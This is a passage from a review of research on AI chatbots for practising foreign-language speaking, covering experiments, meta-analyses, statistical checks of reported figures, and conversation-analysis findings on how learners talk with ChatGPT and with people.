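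In *Enhancing EFL Speaking Skills with AI-Powered Word Guessing*, Pituxcoosuvarn, Tanimura and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human partners in the same speaking activity. They built Taboo Talks, a game in which one player describes a word without using certain obvious clues and the other guesses it. In a single session of about 90 minutes, 18 Japanese university students played once with an AI partner and once with another student. Part of any difference could come from warming up, so the researchers varied which partner came first.

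Before, between and after the games, students read a passage of about four sentences, turned it over and retold it in English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, helped score the retellings from 1 to 5. Only 13 students had usable recordings of all three retellings. Their fluency rose by an average of 1.00 point after the AI game and 0.64 after the human game, while accuracy rose by 0.40 after both. Sentence complexity improved more after the AI game, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

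A session this short can show a warm-up effect but hardly a lasting improvement in someone's English. Repetition may also have helped, since in the two examples that the paper prints, the student retells a passage about pet cafés all three times. One student improved from "people who loves animals but cannot get pet in house" on the first attempt to "people who love animals but cannot have pets at house" on the third.

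During the games, students scored much higher for fluency with the AI than with people. A likely reason is the difference in transcription. Software transcribed the AI games and may have left out the kinds of hesitations that people wrote down when they transcribed the human games by hand.

Accuracy may depend on how a chatbot corrects its users. *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of correcting learners, but it measured how they felt, not how well they spoke. Twenty South Korean adults tried each version during a one-hour visit. One version displayed written corrections. Another rephrased what the learner had said in a neutral synthetic voice. The third, AI Twin, did the same in a copy of the learner's own voice. If someone said, "I want one hot latte... medium size", it might say, "Can I have a medium hot latte?" and the chatbot playing the barista would respond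 to the rephrased request.

On a six-point scale of emotional engagement, the written corrections averaged 4.03, the neutral voice 4.77 and AI Twin 4.83. Learners preferred rephrasing, but hearing it in their own voice made no measurable difference. One participant said of the explicit corrections that "it really hurt my feelings". The study had no speaking test, and the researchers say they weren't trying to measure learning.

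Such a test might reveal a drawback in their design. The barista never hears the learner's original sentence, so the learner never has to make it understandable. According to Swain's output hypothesis, learners should learn less from this than from a chatbot that waits for them to try again. An experiment comparing the two designs on accuracy would be more useful than another comparison between a chatbot and no chatbot.

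### Checking Mousazadeh's figures

*Generative AI and Oral Proficiency* (Mousazadeh, 2026) reports one of the strongest results, but its numbers are inconsistent with each other. The study involved 380 learners aged 14 to 35 in the Iranian provinces of Tehran and Isfahan. Half practised with ChatGPT through a custom app and half did the same tasks in pairs. Both groups had three 30-minute sessions a week for eight weeks. Two raters scored recorded interviews out of 20 without knowing which group each learner belonged to. The large sample, equal practice time, human partners and blind marking would make the study valuable if its numbers were consistent.

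| Where the figure comes from | Gain with ChatGPT | Gain with pair work | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Results | 2.35 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Implied by the test of whether the gains differed | – | – | about 0.7 |
| Implied by the test that adjusts for starting scores | – | – | about 1.1 |

The first two rows can't both be right. The abstract gives an average gain of 2.90 for the ChatGPT group, but a gain of only 2.50 for the women in it, who it says improved most. The subgroup with the largest gain can't have gained less than the whole group. The figures in the results section are consistent on this point, with women gaining 2.50 and men 2.20, which averages 2.35.

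The third row comes from a statistic called F, which becomes larger as a difference between groups stands out more clearly from the variation within them. Mousazadeh reports an F of 48.73 for the difference in improvement. With two groups of equal size, it converts to an effect size like this, where N is the total number of learners:

$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{N}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{48.73}{380}} \approx 0.72$$

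Unlike the discrepancy in the Georgian example, this one can't be explained by a different choice of standard deviation. The test compares the two groups' gains against the variation in those gains, which is also how Mousazadeh arrives at 1.18. Given the gains and standard deviations in the results section, F should have been about 120. The other main test, which adjusts for starting scores, has an F close to that (124.86), so 48.73 may be the mistake, though a reader can't be sure.

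The reported difference between men and women has the same problem. ChatGPT's advantage over pair work was 2.0 points for women and 1.7 for men. With about 95 people in each subgroup and the variation shown in the paper, that 0.3-point gap should produce an F of about 1, which is far from significant. Mousazadeh reports an F of 9.34 and bases part of the discussion on it, suggesting that Iranian women may feel safer speaking to a partner that doesn't judge them. These figures don't support that explanation, though it may be true.

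It's also unclear whether the ChatGPT group spoke during practice. Mousazadeh calls it speaking practice, and one sample correction begins "You said 'he go'". But the paper describes speech recognition only for transcribing the test interviews, names a text model (GPT-4 Turbo) for the practice, and leaves the effects of "speech-enabled LLMs" on pronunciation to future research. If the learners typed, the study would show that eight weeks of typing improved their speaking far more than eight weeks of speaking did, which would be surprising and would need much better evidence.

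Every version of the figures favours ChatGPT, so a real advantage might remain after correction. But until Mousazadeh corrects the errors or releases the data, the study shouldn't count as evidence for any particular effect size, or for voice chatbots at all.

### Other explanations for the gains

*AI-enhanced informal digital learning of English* (Ali, 2026) found an even larger effect, possibly because the control group didn't practise speaking, the skill being tested. The study sorted 120 Egyptian English majors by previous AI use, then randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups spent two hours a week learning outside class. The AI group divided its time between listening and speaking, using a choice of apps that included chatbots, pronunciation tools and Duolingo. The control group listened to podcasts and watched videos.

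After about ten weeks, the AI group's speaking score had risen by 17.13 points and the control group's had fallen by 1.01. The groups finished more than three standard deviations apart, so nearly every AI user would have outscored nearly everyone in the control group. About an hour of speaking a week is unlikely to produce so large a gap. Ali was also one of the two people who marked the tests. The paper's questionnaire results include averages of 5.7 and 6.18 on a scale with a maximum of 5, which is reason enough to treat its other figures with caution.

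The comparison groups in these studies had very different opportunities to speak:

| Study | Random assignment of individuals? | What the comparison group did | How much it probably spoke, compared with the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheon and colleagues | Yes | One-to-one calls with tutors | More |
| Nguyen | Yes, by its own description | Pair work, presentations and discussions | Somewhat less |
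| Guan and colleagues | Yes | Shared one teacher among 24 students | Much less |
| Kintsurashvili and colleagues | Not stated | Parallel tasks with classmates and teacher | Somewhat less |
| Wang and Ganapathy | No, two existing classes | Ordinary lessons | Less |
| Mousazadeh | Not stated | The same tasks in pairs | Unclear |
| Ali | Yes | Podcasts and videos | Hardly at all |

The Korean trial is the only one whose comparison group clearly spoke more than the chatbot users, and it is also where the chatbot's advantage is most doubtful. The advantage is biggest where the other learners hardly spoke. This pattern is what we would expect if much of the benefit came from speaking more, though seven studies with different tests can't prove that the pattern is real. Pooled analyses average such studies, which won't remove a bias that most of them share.

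The gains are still worth something to learners. Someone whose realistic alternative is a podcast, or four questions in a two-hour class, would get the extra speaking as well as whatever else the chatbot provides. The distinction matters more to someone choosing between a chatbot and a willing conversation partner, and the experiments offer them little reason to prefer the chatbot.

Novelty may have helped too. Kintsurashvili and colleagues saw attendance and participation rise in the Copilot group and thought excitement about the project was a likely reason. Better attendance helps students learn whatever the technology, and the excitement may fade by a second year. Nguyen's study lasted 16 weeks, which should have been long enough for some of it to wear off. Guan and colleagues interviewed their 23 chatbot users a few weeks after the sessions finished and found that only seven had practised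 with the AI on their own, and that those seven had struggled to keep it up. Several students found the chatbot useful but dull, and one was tired of having to steer every conversation.

Assigning whole classes creates a different problem. Wang and Ganapathy analyze their 80 students as 80 independent pieces of evidence, but students in the same class influence each other. A few talkative students can make everyone readier to speak, and a dominant one can have the opposite effect. The same teacher taught both classes, which removes one important difference between them. But there was still only one class in each group, and only an experiment with many classes could separate the effect of Doubao from the character of the class that used it.

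Losing participants matters most when the groups lose them unevenly. The Korean trial is therefore more vulnerable than Nguyen's, even though both began with random assignment. Cheon and colleagues could have reduced the problem by asking everyone to take the final test, including those who had stopped using the app. The result would then have shown the effect of offering people a chatbot, not just the effect on those who keep using it.

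Finally, the last test in Georgia mirrored the first, which may explain part of the improvement in both groups. Wang and Ganapathy tested students with short tasks on familiar work-related topics, much like those they had practised with Doubao. Their raters also watched the students live, and the paper describes no attempt to hide which class each student came from. If raters expected the chatbot class to sound more fluent, they may have scored it higher.

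Both groups in Guan and colleagues' study practised IELTS questions before taking an IELTS-style test, so familiarity with the exam can't easily explain the difference between them. The test also gives some evidence on whether confidence gained with a machine carries over to people. After ten weeks of talking to Lucy, students did better in front of a human examiner who was grading them than those who had practised with a teacher. An exam interview is more sheltered than everyday conversation, though, because the examiner asks prepared questions and waits for the answers, while friends and colleagues interrupt, mishear and change the subject.

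## What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines results from many studies to estimate an average effect. Several meta-analyses of chatbots for language learning found an average effect size of about 0.6, which is between small and medium by the field's usual standards. But the studies differ greatly in their results and what their comparison groups did, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular class can expect.

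### Combining several results from each study

A speaking study often produces several results. Researchers might test 40 learners and report separate effect sizes for fluency, grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. A meta-analysis that counted these as four independent results would treat 40 learners as if they were 160. Averaging the four results would avoid that but hide which skills improved.

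A three-level meta-analysis keeps every result and allows for the fact that results from the same study tend to be alike. It models each result like this:

$$g_{ij} = \mu + u_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the effect size for result $i$ in study $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $u_j$ is how far study $j$'s effects tend to lie above or below that average, perhaps because it used a good chatbot or a weak comparison group. The term $v_{ij}$ is how far one result differs from the others in its study, for example because fluency improved more than grammar. The term $e_{ij}$ is the chance error from testing a limited number of learners.

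In *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development*, Hou and Min (2025) applied this model to 89 results from 16 studies of speaking. One study supplied 12 of the 89, with an average effect of only 0.08. A simple average would give that study 12 times the weight of a study that reported one result.

The three-level model gives the study with 12 results much less weight. Hou and Min estimated the variance of the true effects (the square of their standard deviation) at 0.20 between studies and 0.18 within them. With 20 learners in each group, chance adds about 0.10 to the variance of each result. A study with one result has a total variance of 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.48. Averaging 12 results shrinks the within-study and chance parts but not the between-study part, so the total is about 0.20 + 0.28/12 = 0.22. The model weights studies in inverse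 proportion to their variance, so the study with 12 results gets roughly twice the weight of the study with one.

### Similar averages before and after ChatGPT

Hou and Min found an average effect of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.89. Their search ended in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, so most of the chatbots they covered were not based on LLMs. An earlier meta-analysis, *Dialogue systems for language learning* (2022), found an effect of 0.58 for language skills in general.

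*Hype or hope?* (Wang, Bibauw and colleagues, 2026) extended the evidence to 2025. It pooled 237 results from 67 studies with 4,544 participants, including studies of robots and characters in virtual environments as well as ordinary chatbots. The average was again 0.61. LLM chatbots had the highest estimate, at 0.64, but the differences between technologies were not statistically significant.

That is surprising, because LLMs are far better at conversation than the scripted programs that came before them. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from the extra practice, which even a clumsy chatbot can provide. The newer studies may also have used harder tests or stronger comparison groups, which would hide a real improvement in the technology. Comparing different studies can't separate these explanations, but randomly assigning learners to an old or a new chatbot could.

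Two other meta-analyses cover only generative AI but provide less information about speaking. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Promote Second Language Acquisition?* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2025) found an average effect of 0.58 in 41 studies with 3,515 participants. This figure combines all kinds of language learning, with no separate estimate for speaking. Effects were particularly large for vocabulary and for courses lasting one to seven days. A learner can memorise a list of words in a week, so these results may not apply to conversation.

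*Can generative AI really improve language learning?* (Saarela, Gunasekara and Kumarage, 2026) reports large effects across 175 results from 51 studies. These cover confidence and anxiety as well as language skills. Some concern speaking, but the paper doesn't report how many. Saarela and colleagues say the research is heavily concentrated on writing and call for more work on speaking and listening.

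The meta-analyses probably include many of the same studies, so the agreement between their averages is weaker evidence than it seems. Only Hou and Min's meta-analysis is entirely about speaking, and most of the chatbots it covers predate LLMs.

### How far a new result might be from the average

The confidence interval around Hou and Min's average describes how uncertain the average is. A teacher who wants to try a chatbot needs to know how far the effect in a new class could be from that average. This depends on heterogeneity, the variation in true effects from one study or outcome to another.

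Hou and Min's figures allow a rough calculation. Their confidence interval extends about 0.275 either side of the average. Dividing this by 1.99, the multiplier for a 95% interval with 89 results, gives a standard error of 0.14, or a variance of about 0.02. Adding the variances within and between studies gives the standard deviation for a new result:

$$\sqrt{0.18 + 0.20 + 0.02} = \sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

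The 95% prediction range is then

$$0.61 \pm 1.99 \times 0.63 \approx -0.6 \text{ to } 1.9$$

In another study like the pooled ones that measured one aspect of speaking, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.9. The average chatbot user would outscore about 97% of the comparison group at the top of that range and about 27% at the bottom. If true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in six would be below zero.

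A study could find a negative effect even if the chatbot made nobody's English worse. The comparison group might have improved more, for instance by talking to good human partners.

A study's average across many speaking outcomes is easier to predict than a single outcome, because differences between outcomes largely cancel out. The range for such an average, which leaves out the within-study variance, is about −0.3 to 1.5, which is still very wide. Both ranges are approximate because the variances are estimated from only 16 studies. Hou and Min also reset four extreme results to limits of −1.44 and 2.98 before fitting their model, so the original results were even more spread out.

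Small samples explain only part of this spread. Hou and Min estimate that 42% of the variation in results came from differences between studies and 39% from differences within them, which leaves about 19% for chance. More studies would therefore make the average more precise, but they wouldn't make the next class's results much easier to predict. Wang and colleagues' confidence interval, 0.48 to 0.74, is about half as wide as Hou and Min's, but it also describes only the average.

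### Voice, text and grammar

Hou and Min also compared groups of studies to find out when chatbots work best. Voice-only systems had a small average effect of 0.36, while systems that combined voice with text or other visual material had a large one of 0.93. The difference between types of system was statistically significant.

Written words could plausibly help, since a learner who mishears "I'd have gone" as "I have gone" can see the difference on a screen. Many current voice chatbots show a transcript, so they are probably more like the mixed systems than like a smart speaker.

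But the mixed systems may have been better in other ways. Programs that gave learners a goal, such as completing a task, had an average effect of 1.04, compared with 0.43 for programs that just responded to whatever the learner said. If the mixed systems were more often built around goals, the tasks could explain some of the apparent benefit of text. Hou and Min tested these features one at a time, and 16 studies would be too few to separate their effects reliably even if the features were tested together.

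Their results for different speaking skills bear on the prediction that fluency improves more readily than accuracy:

| Skill | Results | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 6 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.30 to 1.64 |
| Vocabulary | 7 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.23 to 1.35 |
| Fluency | 7 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.12 to 1.26 |
| Pronunciation | 7 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.02 to 1.14 |
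| Grammatical accuracy | 8 | 5 | 0.43 | −0.12 to 0.97 |

The effect on grammatical accuracy was the smallest and the only one that was not statistically significant. The theories predict this order, but the results support them only weakly, because the intervals for grammar and fluency overlap almost completely and Hou and Min found no significant difference among the five skills. The true effect on grammar could be zero or larger than the effect on fluency.

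Corrections made no clear difference either. Studies in which the chatbot corrected learners had an average effect of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for those without clear corrections. Corrections may still help, since about half of the 89 results were overall marks for speaking and only eight measured grammar, where corrections should help most. The comparison also groups recasts with pronunciation warnings. Only one of the 16 studies measured interactional competence, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence on whether learners get better at managing a conversation.

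### When the test matches the practice

Wang and colleagues found effects about 2.5 times larger when the test used the same mode as the practice, such as speaking in both. Someone who talks to a chatbot for a month should therefore improve more on a speaking exam than on a written one.

Hou and Min's results may show the same pattern. Text-based chatbots had an average effect on speaking of just 0.07, though this comes from two studies, with a confidence interval of −0.46 to 0.59. This is another reason it matters whether Mousazadeh's learners typed or spoke during practice.

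The difference makes sense because a speaker has a second or two to find a word and pronounce it, while a writer can stop, delete and try again. Someone who learns the word "receipt" by typing may still not be prepared to say it at a shop counter or recognise it when they hear it.

A matching test can also make learners look better than they are. Someone who has rehearsed twenty hotel check-ins with a chatbot will probably do well in a hotel role-play, but may be no better at explaining a leaking tap to a landlord. A fairer test would still be spoken but use new topics and a human partner. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* argues more broadly that researchers' choices of outcome measures significantly limit what anyone can learn from studies of AI in education.

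### Why delayed tests can show larger effects

Wang and colleagues found an average effect of 0.58 on tests given straight after practice and 0.92 on delayed tests, even though learners normally forget some of what they have learned once a course ends. They suggest the larger delayed effect reflects lasting benefits, which is possible, but it doesn't show that learners kept improving.

Many researchers never give a delayed test, so the two averages can come from different sets of studies. Suppose there are ten studies. Eight test learners only at the end of the course and find an effect of 0.5. The other two find 1.1 at the end of the course and 0.9 a month later. The average immediate effect is

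$$\frac{8 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1.1}{10} = 0.62$$

and the average delayed effect is 0.9. The delayed average is higher, even though the effect shrank in both studies that measured it twice.

Researchers who plan a delayed test may also run longer courses or build better chatbots. Some learners may keep using the chatbot between the two tests, or weaker learners may miss the second. An effect size is a gap between groups, so it can grow even while everyone's English gets worse, provided the comparison group forgets faster. That would still be an advantage for the chatbot users. To check whether gains last, a meta-analysis would have to compare immediate and delayed results from the same learners.

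### Studies that never appear

Publication bias can also make averages too high, because researchers are more likely to submit positive results and journals are more likely to publish them. It matters most when studies are small. With 20 learners in each group, an effect has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 and journals published only significant results in favour of chatbots, the published effects would average about 0.8.

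Researchers often check for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. In Hou and Min's plot, small studies with low or negative effects seem to be missing. But sample size didn't predict the size of the effect, so Hou and Min concluded that the gap probably reflects the true results and not bias.

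That argument would be stronger if some of the studies had been large, but 15 of the 16 had fewer than 60 learners, and the biggest had 73. Comparing studies this small can't show what a study of 600 would find.

Jantakoon, Jantakun and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of artificial intelligence in English instruction*, reported an even larger average effect for speaking, about 1.03. To support the reliability of this result, they used a funnel plot and the fail-safe N, which is the number of unpublished studies with no effect needed to make the average non-significant. Even a high fail-safe N provides little reassurance about the size of the effect, because an average can fall from 1.0 to 0.3 and still be significant.

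Correcting for publication bias can make estimates much lower. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses covering many school and university subjects. After correction, the average effect was 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected figure, with a prediction range from −1.5 to 1.9. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023.

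Reducing Hou and Min's 0.61 by the same proportion would leave about 0.2. There is no particular reason to think the bias is equally severe in research on speaking, and it is easier to see how extra speaking practice would help learners than how many uses of AI in schools would. Still, 0.61 is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Weak studies and mixed comparisons

Even a complete set of studies would produce a misleading average if the studies made unfair comparisons. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined the experiments behind two meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education. They checked whether the ChatGPT and comparison groups had the same teaching methods, learning time and practice with the kind of test they would take. Many experiments had changed other parts of the teaching as well as introducing ChatGPT, and many reports left out the details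 needed to judge whether the comparison was fair.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already audited some of the same experiments. They found that only a small minority had both a clear account of what each group did and a valid measure of learning.

Researchers can also introduce errors when they combine the studies. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan's meta-analysis, one of the two that Lawson and colleagues examined, reported an average effect of 0.87 for ChatGPT on learning performance. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* criticised how the pair extracted data from the original studies, and the journal retracted the meta-analysis in April 2026.

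Hou and Min's paper contains a much smaller slip. The text describes a noticeably large effect for practice outside the classroom, but the table gives 0.53 outside and 0.71 inside, with no significant difference. Saarela and colleagues found especially strong effects in informal settings, while Li and colleagues found no difference between learning environments. It is still unclear where chatbot practice works best.

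The mixing of studies with and without comparison groups is harder to fix. Hou and Min accepted studies with no comparison group as long as researchers tested the learners before and after. Kintsurashvili and colleagues' experiment in Georgia shows how much this can matter. The Copilot group gained 2.6 points. Dividing that whole gain by the standard deviation of 2.1 would give an effect of about 1.2, three times the 0.4 left after subtracting the comparison group's gain. Hou and Min used formulas that put both kinds of study on the same scale, but no formula can show how much a particular class would have improved without the chatbot.

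Like the experiments described earlier, studies with a comparison group differ in how much that group spoke. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier meta-analyses, including Hou and Min's, didn't examine these comparison conditions separately. An average effect of 0.6 could result if half the studies found 1.0 against learners who hardly spoke and half found 0.2 against learners who practised with a partner.

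## Recordings of learners talking with AI and with people

Most experiments test learners before and after they practise. Researchers have also recorded the practice itself, which shows how learners speak with AI and with people. Learners have room for long turns with an AI partner, but they get less practice in quick exchanges and in sorting out misunderstandings.

### The same task with a classmate and an AI

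For *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 78 students of German at two universities in Belgium and two in the United States. Each student did the same kind of task twice, once with a classmate and once with an AI partner built on gpt-realtime, an OpenAI speech-to-speech model. To keep the order from distorting the results, 46 students started with the classmate and 32 with the AI.

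The task was a spot-the-difference game about a haunted house. The partners had slightly different versions of the same four rooms, for example with a ghost moved or an object missing, and had to find the differences by talking in German. The AI worked from written descriptions of its rooms because it had invented too many details when given the pictures in pilot tests. Before each conversation, the student described their own picture alone, which gave the researchers a sample of words the student already used.

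Software transcribed the recordings and logged the timing of every word. The researchers used these timings to calculate how long students waited before answering, how long their turns lasted and what share of the conversation they spent speaking. They counted any silence of at least 0.3 seconds within a student's turn as a pause.

| Average per student | With a classmate | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
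| Length of the conversation | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Number of turns the student took | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Length of the student's turns | 7.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Words in each of the student's turns | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Delay before the student answered | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Share of the conversation the student spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Share of the student's turns spent pausing | 15% | 12% |

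All of these differences were statistically significant. The differences in delay, speaking share and pausing also went in the same direction at all four universities. The last five rows leave out conversations in which the student took fewer than eight turns, including 15 of the 78 with the AI.

Classmates swapped short remarks quickly and shared the time almost equally. With the AI, students alternated between speaking and listening at length, which Scheinberg and colleagues liken to a supported monologue. The speaking shares and conversation lengths suggest that students spoke for about six minutes with a classmate and just under four with the AI. If a learner spoke for 37% of the eight-minute chatbot call in the earlier example, they would get about three minutes of speaking instead of four. That is still six times what each student gets in a class of 40.

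The AI took up this much time even though the researchers had told it not to. After the pilot tests, they instructed it to speak informally, keep to one or two sentences, leave students time to answer and avoid too much praise. It still filled more of the conversation than the classmates did. A learner who asks a chatbot to keep its answers short may therefore find that it only partly complies. (The length of chatbot turns comes up again in the Delhi school trial.)

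Part of the contrast comes from how the software divided the conversations into turns. It started a new turn whenever the speaker changed, so a classmate's "mhm" in the middle of a description would split one turn into two. The AI system also treated 0.2 seconds of silence as the end of a turn. If a student stopped for a second to find a word and the AI started speaking, the software counted that silence as a gap between turns and left it out of the pause figures. This may make students look more fluent with the AI than they were. Classmates also met in person or on Zoom, where they could usually see when the other was about to speak, while the AI conversations were audio only.

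The larger differences, in the number of turns and the share of speaking time, are harder to dismiss. Long turns are good practice for a presentation or an exam answer, where nobody else is trying to speak, but they are less like a conversation with colleagues over lunch. If chatbot users mostly practise long answers, they will tend to have an advantage in speaking exams that ask for them. That would fit the larger effects that Wang and colleagues found when the test matched the practice.

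### Reusing the partner's words

Scheinberg and colleagues found that the AI introduced about 80 new German words per conversation and classmates about 36. They counted a word as taken up if the partner had used it first and the student hadn't used it in the solo description, leaving out about 700 very common words. Students took up 9.3% of the AI's new words and 16.2% of their classmates', or roughly seven words and six. The researchers found no reliable difference in uptake after allowing for how much the partner and the student had said.

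The AI had a clearer advantage in grammar. The researchers looked for short phrases such as *einen Teppich* ("a carpet"), in which the article must match the noun's gender and role in the sentence. They checked whether the partner had used the same phrase shortly before the student's first use of it. Students reused 5.2 phrases per conversation with the AI and 3.2 with a classmate when the researchers counted only the partner's last 15 phrases of this kind, so that the AI didn't benefit from talking more. This difference remained significant after adjustment, but the adjusted difference over whole conversations was not significant (p = 0.090).

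Scheinberg and colleagues suggest that the AI's complete, well-formed sentences are easier to copy than another learner's fragments and restarts. This is plausible, because if the AI asks in a full German sentence whether you can see a carpet, you can reuse most of the question in your answer, while a classmate who just says "Teppich?" gives you no article to reuse.

But the partners were also describing nearly identical rooms, so a student who says *einen Teppich* soon after the AI does may have borrowed the phrase, or may simply have got to the carpet in their own description. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. Students also weren't noticeably more accurate with the AI, getting 82% of the grammar in these phrases right, compared with 80% with classmates. They rarely corrected a mistake after hearing the right form, doing so 27 times in all with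 the AI and 38 times with classmates.

The turn-taking results probably apply to learners of English too, since they concern how people and machines share a conversation. It is less certain that the grammar results apply, because English articles don't change with gender or case. An English learner might still pick up a phrase like "on the wall" in the same way.

Nobody retested the students, so the recordings show what they could reuse within minutes but not what they remembered later. *Testing the Output Hypothesis* found that the two can differ. A useful follow-up would give each student a new picture a week later and compare their use of phrases they had borrowed with their use of phrases they had heard but not repeated.

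Of the 55 students who completed surveys before and after, 67% liked talking with the AI. Those who paused less were more satisfied, but satisfaction did not depend on how many words or phrases they picked up. A session can therefore feel successful because the learner spoke smoothly, even if they picked up no new language.

### Long silences and constant praise

Conversation analysis shows details of the exchanges that averages like these leave out. It transcribes speech closely, including overlaps and silences timed to a tenth of a second. *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) uses this method to compare 30 recordings of English learners talking with ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking with proficient speakers. Every conversation began with the same instruction, which was to act as a classmate meeting the learner on a Monday after the weekend.

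When one learner mentioned a trip to Seattle, the human partner said a quiet "wow", added "very exciting" and asked how long the trip had been. Some of the partner's turns were only a word or two long, and some overlapped with the learner's. In Waring's example with ChatGPT, every turn was several sentences long. One learner described a relaxing weekend at home with her husband and got no reaction, so she added that she wanted to do it again. ChatGPT answered 1.8 seconds later that this sounded "really cozy". Between people, a silence that long usually means the listener disagrees or is about to refuse something, so learners may get the wrong idea of what a pause means.

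The silences were longer still with an older version of ChatGPT. Li and Ning (2026), in *A Conversation Analytic Approach to Interactions Between EFL Learners and GenAI Voice*, studied 60 recordings of 12 Chinese English majors talking with the free voice assistant that ran on ChatGPT-3.5. One student said "Hello" and waited 5.4 seconds for a reply. During later waits and replies, the student fetched a cup, poured some water and drank it while watching or listening to the phone. If a friend didn't answer for five seconds, a speaker would normally repeat or rephrase the question. These students had learned to wait instead, a habit that is less useful with people than with a slow chatbot.

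The evidence on timing is also the most likely to be out of date. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, by Uberti and Malkani, describes how OpenAI removed the separate program that judged when a turn had ended. OpenAI released GPT‑Live after all of Waring's ChatGPT recordings, so the silences may now be shorter. However, its turns may not be shorter, and its reactions may not suit what the learner has said.

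Those reactions were repetitive in Waring's recordings. When a learner said they were preparing for a job interview, ChatGPT replied that this was exciting, then that it could be intense but rewarding, and then asked three questions in a row. It praised learners so regularly that Waring calls it a "perpetual cheerleader". When one learner got stuck after "I like that's" and was silent for three seconds, it replied that this sounded great.

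ChatGPT also rarely reacted as if a learner had told it anything new. When one learner was surprised by what a musical about Michael Jackson revealed about his childhood, ChatGPT remarked on how that childhood had shaped his art. By contrast, a human partner who heard that a learner was going to the cinema asked which film it was, whether it was showing in theatres and whether the learner had really never seen it. Such questions give a learner something to explain and perhaps more reason to keep talking.

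Waring also sees advantages in ChatGPT as a partner. Learners asked it questions, changed the subject and suggested having coffee on Thursday. Students seldom get to start anything in the many classrooms where the teacher asks, a student answers and the teacher evaluates the answer. This is consistent with Scheinberg and colleagues' finding that students spoke less with the AI, because they compared it with a human partner who was available, while Waring compares it with a classroom. Waring's learners had the same opportunities when they spoke one-to-one with a person, but many people learning English abroad have nobody to do that with.

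### When one side doesn't understand

Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair includes the negotiation of meaning that, according to the interaction hypothesis, is useful for learning. In theory, as described earlier, chatbots may understand learners too easily. Waring's recordings suggest a different problem: ChatGPT sometimes failed to understand and carried on anyway.

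One learner, asked which opera they had seen, answered "Moby Dick". After three seconds, ChatGPT called *La Bohème* a classic and said it must have been incredible to see live. A person who hadn't caught the title would probably have asked for it again, and the learner would have had to say it more clearly. This happened when a proficient speaker lost track of a learner's comment about raising children in Stamford and asked "what was that?" The learner tried again with "if you have children?"

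Waring argues that ChatGPT can't have misheard the opera's name because the two titles sound so different. That reasoning works for people but not necessarily for software. When the audio is unclear, a speech system can produce words that are likely in context, and *La Bohème* is a much more famous opera than *Moby-Dick*. The recording shows that ChatGPT didn't ask for clarification, but it can't show whether the trouble lay in the sound, the interpretation or the reply.

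Learners who were looking for a word also got less help from ChatGPT than from human partners. When a learner describing goods in a Japanese outlet shop wondered aloud whether "leftover" was the right word, the human partner offered "it's not new", and the learner accepted it. Another learner asked ChatGPT to repeat and spell a word it had just used, "genres", which sounded to the learner like "chanrus". ChatGPT instead explained what a thriller was and spelled "thriller". The learner had asked for clarification, which should help learning under the interaction hypothesis, but didn't find out what "genres" meant.

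A misunderstanding can lead to good practice if the learner notices it. In Li and Ning's recordings, a student asked for the English name of *xiàncài*, a leafy green vegetable. ChatGPT offered "pickled vegetables", whose Chinese name differs only in tone. The student objected and explained in English that it was a kind of vegetable usually mixed with garlic. A partner who always understood would not have prompted this rewording. In a less successful exchange, a student named the Taylor Swift song "Fortnight", and ChatGPT wrongly said it was not one of hers. The student wondered aloud if they had the wrong title, spelled it out and was offered a different song, then gave up with "forget about it".

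Waring recommends training learners to check whether the AI has understood them and to insist that it listen. A learner can check by asking, "What did I say I saw?" This takes some confidence and enough English to notice that something has gone wrong, so it will work better for intermediate learners than for beginners.

Not every comparison finds a problem with understanding. In *Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence*, Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues (2025) had 75 Japanese university students do English role-plays with human tutors and with an AI agent. In the 24 interactions analysed closely, students appeared to maintain mutual understanding with both kinds of partner, although overlaps and silences were more common with the AI. A role-play with a fixed purpose may leave less room for confusion than an open chat about the weekend.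 Waring's short extracts show what can happen, but neither Waring's paper nor Eguchi and colleagues' abstract reports how often understanding broke down.

How much correction learners get depends on what they ask for. In casual conversation, ChatGPT seldom corrected Li and Ning's students when their meaning was clear. Huang and Hu (2026), in *From Form-Focused Corrections to Learner-Initiated Tasks*, told ten Chinese undergraduates to request feedback after each role-play, and ChatGPT's feedback then focused on grammar and wording. The students were often more interested in continuing the story or trying a new situation, so even the corrections they had requested could interfere with the conversation they wanted.

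### What high-gain pupils did differently

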